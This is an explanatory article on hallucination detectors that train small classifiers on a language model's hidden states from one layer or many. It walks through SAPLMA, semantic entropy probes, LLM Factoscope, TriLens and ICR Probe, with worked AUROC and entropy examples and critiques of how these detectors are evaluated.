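# Hallucination detectors trained on a language model's hidden states across all layers

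## Hidden states, layers and how a hallucination detector is trained on them

A hallucination is an answer from a language model that is false or that its given source does not support. Hallucinations are usually written as fluently and confidently as correct answers, so tone doesn't help identify them. Hallucination detection means scoring each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, which works fairly well but multiplies the computation needed. Another is to check the answer against outside documents. A third is to use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which takes almost no extra computation, but these probabilities reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as about facts.

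A detector can also use the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. Researchers collect these numbers for many right and wrong answers and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The model computes the numbers anyway, so the detector adds very little computation. It needs access to them, which in practice requires an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) or the developer's cooperation.

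Early detectors of this kind took their numbers from a single layer of the model. Newer ones, such as LLM Factoscope, ICR Probe, Cross-Layer Attention Probing and HD-NDEs, use many layers or all of them. Researchers disagree about whether the extra layers are worth using, and understanding the disagreement requires some idea of what a layer does.

### From token to hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers, each of which changes it. The vector for one token after one layer is called a *hidden state*. Each token therefore has 32 hidden states, about 131,000 numbers in all, and a twenty-token answer has about 2.6 million. Detectors are often trained on only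 a few thousand labelled answers. With so many numbers per answer, a classifier can easily learn patterns that occur in those answers only by chance.

Within a layer, two blocks do the work. If x_l is the hidden state of some token after layer l, then

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the output of the attention block and m_l the output of the feed-forward block. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current one. It is the reason that, in "The capital of Australia is", the vector for "is" comes to contain anything about Australia. The feed-forward block handles one token at a time. It takes x_(l−1) + a_l as its input and adds material stored in the model's parameters during training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, describe attention as a router for what is already in the text and the feed-forward blocks as a memory bank. They also point out a snag: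 because m_l depends on a_l, it is hard to tell how much of the feed-forward output is new knowledge and how much merely reinforces what attention brought in.

Both blocks only ever add to the vector. Writing the equation out for all L layers gives

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

and this running sum is the *residual stream*, for which the usual reference is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Both sides of the dispute about layers can appeal to it. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so a late hidden state ought to contain a good deal of what came before. On the other hand, a sum does not reveal its terms (7 may be 3 + 4 or 9 − 2), and two answers could end up at similar final states by quite different routes.

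When researchers say that a layer carries information about truth, they mean that a small classifier can learn to extract that information from the layer with the available training data. No layer contains anything that the text does not already determine, because the model computes every hidden state from the text in its context.

### The logit lens

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix W with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

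p = softmax(W · x_L)

(Real models also rescale x_L just before this step.) Every layer produces a vector of the same length, so we can apply W to x_12 instead. This technique, introduced in 2020 and called the *logit lens*, gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped at layer 12. In GPT-2, the first model it was used on, the early layers often decode to nonsense or to a word that is only the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the eventual word is usually among the most probable, and the remaining layers mostly reorder the leading candidates.

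The logit lens works because the blocks add small changes to a shared vector, which tends to keep the meaning of its coordinates stable from layer to layer. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to succeed, the model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, which is called representational drift. The paper addresses this with a small learned correction for each layer. Drift also matters for detectors, because a direction in the vector that separates true from false at layer 14 may not do so at layer 25.

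### SAPLMA, a probe on one layer

A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), the probe that most later work starts from, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They gave a language model a sentence such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", kept the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer, and passed those 4,096 numbers to a small neural network with three hidden layers (256, 128 and 64 units) and one output between 0 and 1. They used OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which both have 32 layers and are now long superseded. They could not know in advance which layer would work best, so they trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

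Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 sentences, each labelled true or false when it was created. For cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, they filled in templates from tables of facts and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row. ChatGPT wrote the sentences for a sixth topic, general science, and two people checked them. Each classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the remaining one, so memorising facts such as which country a city is in would not have helped it.

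On Llama 2-7b, the layer-16 classifier averaged 83% accuracy across topics, compared with 71% for the last-layer classifier. On OPT-6.7b, the layer-20 classifier was the most accurate, at 71%. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled sentences and asking it directly whether a new sentence was true gave about 54% accuracy, barely above chance.

Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT-6.7b generate its own sentences, and three people fact-checked 245 of them. The detector's accuracy on these fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The best-performing layer also changed from 20 to 28, and they had no good explanation for this. They left combining several layers to future work.

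Accuracy fell partly because the classifier's scores ran too high on the new sentences. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labelled about 70% of them true, when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which for layer 28 was near 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The classifier was therefore better at ranking true sentences above false ones than its accuracy at 0.5 had suggested.

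### AUROC on six answers

For this reason most of the field reports a measure that needs no cut-off, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Take six answers from an imaginary detector:

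| Answer | In fact | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.9 |
| B | hallucinated | 0.7 |
| C | correct | 0.6 |
| D | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| E | correct | 0.3 |
| F | correct | 0.2 |

Three hallucinated and three correct answers make nine pairs. A and B each score higher than all three correct answers, which puts six pairs in the right order. D scores higher than E and F but lower than C, which adds two more, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

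With a cut-off at 0.5, the same detector flags A, B and C. It raises one false alarm and misses D, so it is right on four of the six answers. Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but no score reaches 0.5, so the detector flags nothing and accuracy drops to three of six. SAPLMA had the same problem on the sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, where its layer-28 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 64%.

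AUROC does not account for how rare hallucinations are. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 might catch 39 of them but also flag around 140 correct answers, which many users would find intolerable. Small differences in AUROC may also be noise. With 200 hallucinated and 200 correct answers in the test set, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Comparing two detectors on the same answers removes some of that noise, but a lead of 0.01 on one small test set is still weak evidence that one detector is better.

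### Who wrote the answer?

SAPLMA's two data sets represent two kinds of experiment that papers often report side by side. In a *supplied-answer test*, the model reads right and wrong answers that someone else wrote. In a *generated-answer test*, the model writes its own answers, which a person, a matching rule or another model then labels as right or wrong.

Detectors tend to score high when they are tested on answers supplied by a benchmark. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of supplied answers. The best layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000. Methods that sample several answers and look for disagreement scored at most 0.541 in the same experiment. These methods generate new answers from the question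 alone, so they measure the model's own uncertainty and nothing about the supplied answer. Aiersilan makes the same point and does not count the result against sampling.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on trivia, arithmetic and medical questions and labelled the answers by matching them against the answer key. Its single-layer linear probe, at the layer that did best on validation data, scored between 0.70 and 0.82 in eight of nine combinations of model and data set, and 0.51 in the ninth, the smallest model on medical questions. The models and questions differ from Aiersilan's, so the gap between the two studies does not cleanly measure how much the change of test lowers the score.

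Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, for which they rebuilt SAPLMA. The original description was vague about the token position, but they found in the code that it was the last token, and they closely reproduced the published results. They then made the supplied sentences harder by choosing false values that the model itself found plausible, which lowered the best average accuracy for Llama 2-7b from 83% to 77%. They also had both models answer questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, ten times each, kept the questions that a model got right about half the time, and used GPT-4o mini to label the answers. New probes trained on these answers had an average accuracy between 56% and 59% at every layer they tried, and adjusting the cut-off did not fix the low accuracy.

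That last test is unusually hard because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe can't raise its score by recognising hard questions. In an ordinary test on generated answers, a probe can raise its score considerably this way, which probably contributes to some of the scores around 0.8. Still, the drop is large enough that a result from supplied answers should not count as evidence about a model's own mistakes without a further experiment.

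The writers of supplied answers may leave clues in length or style that have nothing to do with truth. Generated answers avoid that problem but need accurate labels. If a matching rule marks a correct paraphrase as wrong, the probe is trained to treat a correct answer as a hallucination.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe without knowing which answers were correct. The input is again one hidden state from one layer. They tried taking it from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and from the last token of the answer, just before the marker that ends it. The probe uses logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability.

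What the probe learns to predict is the model's uncertainty about meaning. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers and grouped those that meant the same, using a second model to check whether each answer implied the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the *semantic entropy* is

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

If seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.80 with natural logarithms. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if they all differ. Kossen and colleagues split the entropy values into "high" and "low" at the point that left the least spread within the two groups, and trained the probe to predict that label. Training requires the ten samples, but the trained probe needs only a single hidden state.

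The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse before the answer than after it. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. Some of the highest scores deserve less weight, because one biomedical data set contains many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

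Semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness labels detected errors about equally well on data similar to their training data. On tasks absent from training, the entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher in AUROC, depending on the model. They performed worse than methods that sample ten answers each time. They are also not trained to catch errors that the model repeats consistently, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

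### One cell, a column or a row

Both probes read a single cell from a grid. Suppose a model with only four layers completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and splits that name into two tokens. Writing x(3, 2) for the hidden state after layer 3 at the second token shown, part of the grid looks like this:

| | "is" | "Syd" | "ney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 4** | x(4, 1) | x(4, 2) | x(4, 3) |
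| **Layer 3** | x(3, 1) | x(3, 2) | x(3, 3) |
| **Layer 2** | x(2, 1) | x(2, 2) | x(2, 3) |
| **Layer 1** | x(1, 1) | x(1, 2) | x(1, 3) |

SAPLMA on layer 3 would use only x(3, 3). A *layer trajectory* follows one token through the model's layers, which is a column read upwards: x(1, 3), x(2, 3), x(3, 3), x(4, 3). A *token trajectory* follows the text at one layer, which is a row: x(3, 1), x(3, 2), x(3, 3). Azaria and Mitchell already had both extensions in mind in 2023, when they wanted to combine layers and to study how the activations develop as the model adds words. The two trajectories are easy to confuse because either could be described as "dynamics" or "evolution".

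The argument for using hidden states from all layers is that the way they change from layer to layer as the model produces an answer carries information that no single layer holds. Zhang and colleagues object that a probe on one layer captures a single state and misses the updates that produced it. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) start from a more modest hypothesis, that the useful layers differ from task to task, so a detector should be able to weigh them all.

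These are different claims, and only Zhang and colleagues' depends on the path itself. For example, one coordinate of the hidden state might be positive or negative with equal chance at layer 10 and again at layer 20, with the two signs always matching in correct answers and never matching in hallucinated ones. A probe that reads this coordinate at either layer alone would score 0.5, while one that reads both could score 1.0, because the information is entirely in the path. If the signal instead sits at layer 14 for one task and layer 22 for another, a cross-layer detector will beat a probe fixed at the wrong layer, but so will a single-layer probe whose layer is chosen for each task using validation data.

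The best layer varies. In Aiersilan's tests on natural-language data, linear probes performed best between layers 13 and 18 of 32 for the Llama and Mistral models, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer depended on both the model and the data set, and was usually between the middle and the end of the network. This variation makes it risky to rely on one fixed layer, but it isn't evidence that the path across layers carries useful information.

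The rival hypothesis is that neighbouring layers largely repeat the same signal, as expected from a running sum, so reading several layers would help mainly by averaging out noise. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used supplied answers and gained less than 0.01 AUROC over the best single layer by reading several. A cross-layer detector may beat a last-layer probe only because it has access to a better layer. To show that the path across layers matters, it has to beat a *best-layer probe* trained on the same data, with the layer chosen without looking at the test answers.

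## LLM Factoscope: following the predicted word from layer to layer

*LLM Factoscope* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2023; revised July 2024) introduced an early cross-layer detector. The detector takes four kinds of measurement at every layer while the model predicts a word, and a neural network trained on these measurements classifies whether the word is a factual answer. The paper reports tests on GPT2-XL (a 2019 model from OpenAI), Llama 2, Vicuna (a chat model made from Llama) and StableLM (from Stability AI), all long superseded.

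LLM Factoscope judges only the next word a model predicts, rather than a whole answer. The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is", and predicts the next word from the hidden states at the last token. Factoscope therefore examines the hidden states at "is" across the layers.

### Four measurements at every layer

One of the four inputs is the *activation map*, a table of the model's internal activations with one row per layer. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model it has 32 rows and thousands of columns. The other three inputs come from decoding each layer into words, as the logit lens does. They are much smaller:

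- the rank of the final word at each layer, meaning its position when all the words in the vocabulary are sorted by probability;
- the similarity between the ten most probable words at one layer and the ten most probable at the next;
- the probabilities of the ten most probable words at each layer.

With 32 layers, that makes 32 ranks, 31 similarities and 320 probabilities, against more than a hundred thousand numbers in the activation map.

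Suppose that an imaginary model with four layers completes the sentence with "Canberra":

| Layer | Most probable word | Its probability | Rank R of "Canberra" | 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Canberra | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Sydney | 0.40 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | located | 0.08 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | the | 0.03 | 20,000 | 0.00005 |

Raw ranks would make a poor input because a move from rank 20,000 to rank 10,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would outweigh a move from 2 to 1, which matters far more. LLM Factoscope therefore rescales the ranks. The printed formula fails at rank 2, and the intended one seems to be 1/R, where R is the rank. This gives 1 for rank 1, 0.5 for rank 2 and 0.01 for rank 100, so nearly all the variation comes from the top few ranks. If the model always outputs its most probable word, the value at the last layer is 1 for every answer, right or wrong, so only the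 values from earlier layers can help the detector.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) found some independent evidence that the path of the final word differs between right and wrong answers. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, they studied Llama2-7B-chat with more than 30,000 prompts based on COUNTERFACT, a collection of factual statements also included in Factoscope's data. They looked for facts that the model got right under one wording and wrong under another. The model had evidently memorised these facts, so ignorance could not explain the errors.

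When the answer was right, the output word typically became the top prediction around layer 20 of 32 and remained so, whereas the logit lens usually showed wrong output words clearly only in the last two layers. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, showed traces of the wrong words well before layer 20. The model may therefore have started leaning towards the wrong word much earlier, in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

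The timing of the word's rise seems to matter more than how high it ranks. Among the layers before the output, Jiang and colleagues identified the one where the eventual output word most often ranked first. At that layer, the word ranked first in 78% of the correct cases and 68% of the wrong ones, and it was among the top five in 93% of both. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, on the output word's probability curve across the layers, and it detected hallucinations with 88% accuracy. This suggests that a short sequence of numbers about one word can contain much of the information needed to detect hallucinations, without any activation map.

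### Learning a distance between answers

Factoscope passes its inputs to separate sub-models of two kinds. One kind is ResNet18, an 18-layer network designed for recognising images, which Factoscope uses to process the activation map as if it were a picture. ResNet18 slides small filters over a grid to pick up local patterns, then combines them into larger ones. Unlike in a picture, only the rows of the map have a meaningful order. Neighbouring rows are neighbouring layers, but the columns could be shuffled without changing anything about the language model.

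A GRU (gated recurrent unit) reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a running memory at each step. This suits inputs whose order matters, such as the ranks. A GRU can learn to treat 100, 2, 1 differently from 100, 90, 1, although both sequences end at 1.

The detector combines the outputs of the sub-models into one vector, called an *embedding*. Training does not ask the network to output "factual" or "non-factual" directly. Instead it moves the embeddings of answers with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. Each training step uses three answers: an anchor a, a positive p with the same label as the anchor, and a negative n with the opposite label. The *triplet loss* is

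loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1.0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and 1.0 is the margin that He and colleagues chose. Suppose that the anchor is 0.8 from the positive and 1.5 from the negative. The order is already right, but the loss is 0.8 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.3, so training continues to separate them. Once the negative is at least 1.8 away, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

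To classify a new answer, Factoscope compares its embedding with those of 100 labelled examples, the *support set*, and assigns it the label of the nearest one. An operator could swap in new examples without retraining the network. The method outputs only a label, with no graded score, so the results below are accuracies rather than AUROCs.

### Accuracy on familiar relations

He and colleagues assembled 247,246 prompts with known answers. In this generated-answer test, they let each language model continue the prompts and labeled the result "factual" if the first word it produced matched the known answer and "non-factual" if it did not.

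LLM Factoscope also balances the two classes within each relation (a type of fact, such as a country's capital or a film's director). Otherwise, a detector could score well just by learning that the model usually gets capitals right and directors wrong. With balanced classes, recognising the relation gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

Factoscope reached between 96.1% and 98.3% accuracy, depending on the language model. Two single-layer baselines, one of them SAPLMA, scored between 78.5% and 88.8%. Factoscope led by at least 7 points on every model, which is more than sampling noise can explain. The StableLM data had fewer than 5,000 examples, about 30% of them for testing (the paper gives the split as 80:20, but its counts are closer to 70:30). Even with a test set of that size, an accuracy of 97% has a standard error of only about half a point. However, the test prompts covered the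 same relations as the training prompts. He and colleagues ran a separate test that left out one relation at a time.

LLM Factoscope also reports results for reduced versions of the detector (an ablation). One scored only 73.6%, more than 22 points below the full detector's lowest result on any model and below every score of the single-layer baselines. The detector's accuracy clearly depends on its design, but it is less clear what this implies about layers. All four inputs span the whole depth of the model, so removing one tests whether that kind of measurement is useful. Testing the value of reading many layers would require giving the same network the same kinds of measurement from only one layer.

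### What the baselines could see

The simpler baseline in *LLM Factoscope* read layer 31 of 48 in GPT2-XL, layer 23 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna models, layer 32 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter ones, and layer 12 of StableLM. These choices are reasonable and much fairer than always using the last layer. But Azaria and Mitchell got their best results on Llama 2-7b from layer 16 rather than 23, and *LLM Factoscope* does not state which layer its version of SAPLMA read. Some of Factoscope's lead could therefore come from comparing it with probes that did not read the best layer.

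Factoscope also differs from the baselines by using word ranks, word probabilities, a larger network, a different training objective and a nearest-example classifier. A single-layer probe might close part of the gap if it were better trained or also received the model's final word probabilities.

A baseline at layer 23 is also at a disadvantage because the predicted word may not yet be explicit there, particularly for wrong answers. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers often became readable only at the very end. By the last layer the word is explicit, because the next step is to output it. Factoscope also uses the late layers, so it can identify the word more easily. This would help whenever the word alone reveals the label, as it sometimes does in this data set.

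### Vague answers count as errors

A language model that continues "The capital of Australia is" with "a beautiful city" has made no false claim, but a rule that checks the first word would label the continuation non-factual because "a" is not "Canberra". The same rule would reject "the city of Canberra", which is correct. He and colleagues give their own example, a vague continuation of a prompt about *The Beekeeper* that Factoscope marks as non-factual.

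The detector may thus have learned, in part, whether the output contains a name at all. That is much easier than telling a right name from a wrong one, and it hardly requires hidden states, since a simple rule could check the output for a name.

Jiang and colleagues give a rough idea of how common such cases are. They sorted about 200 of Llama2-7B-chat's errors by hand and found 109 wrong entities, 38 expressions of uncertainty and 57 irrelevant continuations, so 47% of the errors named no wrong entity. Asked for the professional field of Isaac Barrow, a mathematician, the model replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Jiang and colleagues had reworded their prompts to draw out specific answers, and they accepted the right answer anywhere in the first ten tokens. Cruder prompts and a rule that checks only the first word could therefore produce a larger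 share of such errors. On the other hand, they used a chat model, which may hedge more than the plain Llama 2 or GPT2-XL.

If Factoscope's data had the same mix, a rule that flagged only vague continuations, those without a specific answer, would be right on all of the correct half and 47% of the wrong half. Its accuracy would be about 73%, close to the weaker baseline results but too low to explain Factoscope's 96.1%. To reach 96.1% with no false alarms, a detector must catch about 92% of all errors, which means catching some 85% of the wrong names even if it flags every vague continuation. So unless vague continuations were far more common in this data than in Jiang and colleagues' sample, Factoscope must also have been detecting many wrong names. Vague continuations make the task easier for every detector, and they probably help Factoscope more than a probe at layer 23.

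### Wrong names that take the same route as right ones

Wrong names are also easier to detect in some cases than in others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors by how much the model relied on the subject of the question. In the paper's example, a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which leads to a correct answer if the question is where he studied or worked and a wrong one if it is where he was born. For an obscure subject, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city more or less from the prompt alone.

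Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. If the shift was greater than the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination*. Otherwise it was an *unassociated hallucination*. They then trained classifiers to distinguish each type from correct answers, with 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. The AUROCs for Llama-3-8B were:

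| Input to the classifier | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name, all layers | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row in particular casts doubt on claims that detectors find a signal of truth. Page views contain no information about the model's computation, but they separate unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87 because the model has learned less about obscure people. Balancing the classes within each relation, as He and colleagues did, does not remove this clue. If the film directors that a model gets right are the famous ones, a detector can still learn to recognise how famous a director is.

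Following the computation through the layers does not obviously solve the problem with associated errors. Cheang and colleagues corrupted hidden states at one layer after another to see where this changed the output, and the pattern for associated errors closely resembled the one for correct answers. In both cases, the model built a strong representation of the subject, carried it to the last token in the middle layers and ended with concentrated output probabilities. A detector that looks for predictions that form late or with low confidence would have little evidence to separate the two. Attention weights, the only input in the table that covers all layers, also did worse on these errors than the hidden state from the last layer alone. However, Cheang and colleagues did not test word ranks or Factoscope itself, whose learned embedding could still find a difference that their measures missed.

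A detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss every associated error. Associated errors were only 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors in this experiment. On a data set with that mix of errors and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a detector that missed every associated error but made no other mistakes would be right 92% of the time. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones, compared with 1% and 94% among the least popular. People tend to ask about well-known subjects, so such a detector could be considerably less accurate in use than on a data set full of obscure ones.

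### TriLens, a smaller detector of the same kind

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is a later method that also decodes every layer but omits most of LLM Factoscope's other steps. It reduces the next-word probabilities at each layer to their entropy, which is low when one word dominates. Semantic entropy uses the same formula, but applies it to the meanings of sampled answers rather than to possible next words within one pass. Because entropy does not depend on which words are most likely, TriLens tracks how settled the prediction is without following any particular word.

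At every layer, TriLens decodes the residual stream as well as the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. This gives three numbers per layer, or 84 for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues tested the detector with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering data sets. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94, compared with 0.70 to 0.83 for SAPLMA.

They also checked whether the gain came just from having more inputs. Copying the residual stream's entropy three times barely changed the result, while adding the entropy from either block improved it in all 12 combinations of model and data set. Replacing the small neural network with a linear classifier lowered AUROC by about 0.03 on average. A linear classifier could therefore pick up most of the signal without a ResNet or a support set.

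These tests differ from Factoscope's in who wrote the answers. For at least two of the four data sets, HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, Yang and colleagues used the right and wrong examples that come with the benchmark. By their account, the method works because the model may internally recall the correct word while reading the wrong one, and this conflict raises the entropy. The conflict may not occur when the model writes the wrong word itself. In Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, for example, the probabilities were concentrated. SAPLMA also scored higher in one of the 12 combinations, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with 0.83 against 0.81.

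## ICR Probe: one number per layer for what drives each update

TriLens measures the attention and feed-forward blocks separately at every layer. ICR Probe (Zhang et al., 2025) uses one number per layer, the *ICR score* (information contribution to residual stream), intended to show which of the two blocks drove the change in the hidden state. A small classifier takes the scores from all layers, so an answer from a 32-layer model becomes a list of 32 numbers. A probe on one layer of the same model typically takes about 4,000 numbers as input.

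The idea builds on work by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), who traced how language models do arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues inferred from it that the balance between the two blocks may be related to how well a model performs. If so, the balance might differ between right and wrong answers.

### From an update to a score

At each layer, the hidden state of a token changes by

Δx = x_l − x_(l−1) = a_l + m_l

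To measure the balance, Zhang and colleagues check whether the update points towards the tokens that received the most attention. They reject the more obvious measure, a_l's share of this sum, because m_l itself depends on a_l.

The check compares two lists, each with one entry for every token in the context, including the current one. The first list describes the direction of the update. If c_j is the hidden state of the j-th context token after the same layer, the projection of the update onto it is

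p_j = (Δx · c_j) / |c_j|

Here Δx · c_j is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and |c_j| is the length of c_j. The projection is positive when the update points broadly the same way as c_j, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the update points broadly the opposite way. A softmax then turns the projections into the first list, P.

The second list, Q, describes attention. Each of the parallel heads in an attention block computes a raw score for how relevant every context token is to the current one. Zhang and colleagues average these scores over all heads and apply a softmax to the result. The model applies the softmax inside each head instead, so Q is a summary across heads and not a distribution that any head used.

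They then keep only the 20 tokens with the highest values in Q and compare the two lists on those tokens. The comparison uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With M = (P + Q)/2, the average of the two lists,

ICR = ½ Σ P_j log₂(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ Q_j log₂(Q_j / M_j)

The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The published algorithm has no step that rescales the lists to add up to 1 after dropping tokens. Without that rescaling, the score for a long context would also depend on how much of P and Q the 20 tokens cover.

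On Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, keeping 20 tokens gave an AUROC 0.008 to 0.029 higher than using all of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to removing irrelevant tokens. Keeping 30 tokens instead of 20 made almost no difference on three data sets and lowered the AUROC by 0.014 on the fourth.

### One layer with three tokens

Suppose that an imaginary model has read "Australia's capital is", split into three tokens, and that its hidden states have only two entries. At some layer, the state of "is" changes by Δx = (2, 1). The table shows the steps, with two invented versions of the attention list:

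| Token | State after the layer | Projection p | P | Q, first case | Q, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Australia's" | (3, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "capital" | (0, 5) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "is" | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

For "Australia's", the projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 0)/3 = 2. The softmax of 2, 1 and 0 gives the values of P. With only three tokens, the limit of 20 has no effect.

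In the first case, attention is spread over the tokens much as the projections are, and the ICR score is 0.003. In the second case, most of the attention goes to "is", although the update does not point towards it. M is now (0.38, 0.22, 0.40), the two sums in the formula are 0.373 and 0.354, and the ICR score is half their total, 0.36.

### Does the score show which block drove the update?

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update and the feed-forward block mainly reinforced it, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block dominated. Under this interpretation, the first case above is an attention-driven update and the second is a feed-forward one.

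This interpretation assumes that the vector attention adds points towards the states of the tokens it came from, but often it doesn't. The attention block multiplies those states by learned matrices before adding them to the current token's state, and these matrices can turn a vector in almost any direction. The second case could therefore arise even if the feed-forward block added nothing.

The score also depends on the size of the update, even when the balance between a_l and m_l stays the same. If both doubled in the example, Δx would become (4, 2). With the final states unchanged, the projections would double and the softmax would exaggerate the differences between them. P would become (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and the score in the first case would rise from 0.003 to 0.07.

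One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments gives more reason for doubt. They replaced Q with a uniform distribution, which gives every token equal attention. In the example, both cases then score 0.10, because the score now reflects only how unevenly the projections are spread. On Gemma-2, the resulting detector still reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full version. On average, it kept about 87% of the full version's margin over guessing.

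Most of the signal therefore seems to come from how concentrated the update's direction is, which can be measured without comparing the blocks. However, the formula for this version omits the selection step, so the real attention weights may still have selected the 20 tokens.

The pattern across layers does not clearly support the interpretation either. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was low in layers 0 to 3, peaked around layers 10 to 15 and declined after layer 21, with much the same pattern on all four data sets. If low scores mean that attention drives the update, attention dominates at the beginning and end of the network and the feed-forward blocks dominate in the middle. But Zhang and colleagues summarise the arithmetic study as finding the reverse, with feed-forward blocks most influential in early and deep layers and attention in between. Both findings could be right, since the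 tasks differed, but the earlier work does not confirm the new measure.

A direct test would be fairly easy, because the model computes a_l and m_l separately. Researchers could compare the score with the relative sizes of the two outputs, or remove one output and check whether the score changes as predicted. *ICR Probe* reports neither test. The score can still help detect hallucinations, regardless of what it measures.

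### A classifier with under 16,000 parameters

Every token in an answer has one ICR score per layer. Zhang and colleagues average each layer's scores over the answer's tokens and train a small neural network on the averages. The network has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units and one output. For Gemma-2, which has 42 layers, it has 15,873 weights and biases, plus a few hundred parameters for normalisation.

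Zhang and colleagues compare this with 110,000 parameters for SAPLMA, which appears to be a mistake. The first layer alone of the network Azaria and Mitchell described has 4,096 × 256, or about 1.05 million, weights, and the whole network has about 1.09 million parameters. ICR Probe is thus almost 70 times smaller than SAPLMA, rather than seven times.

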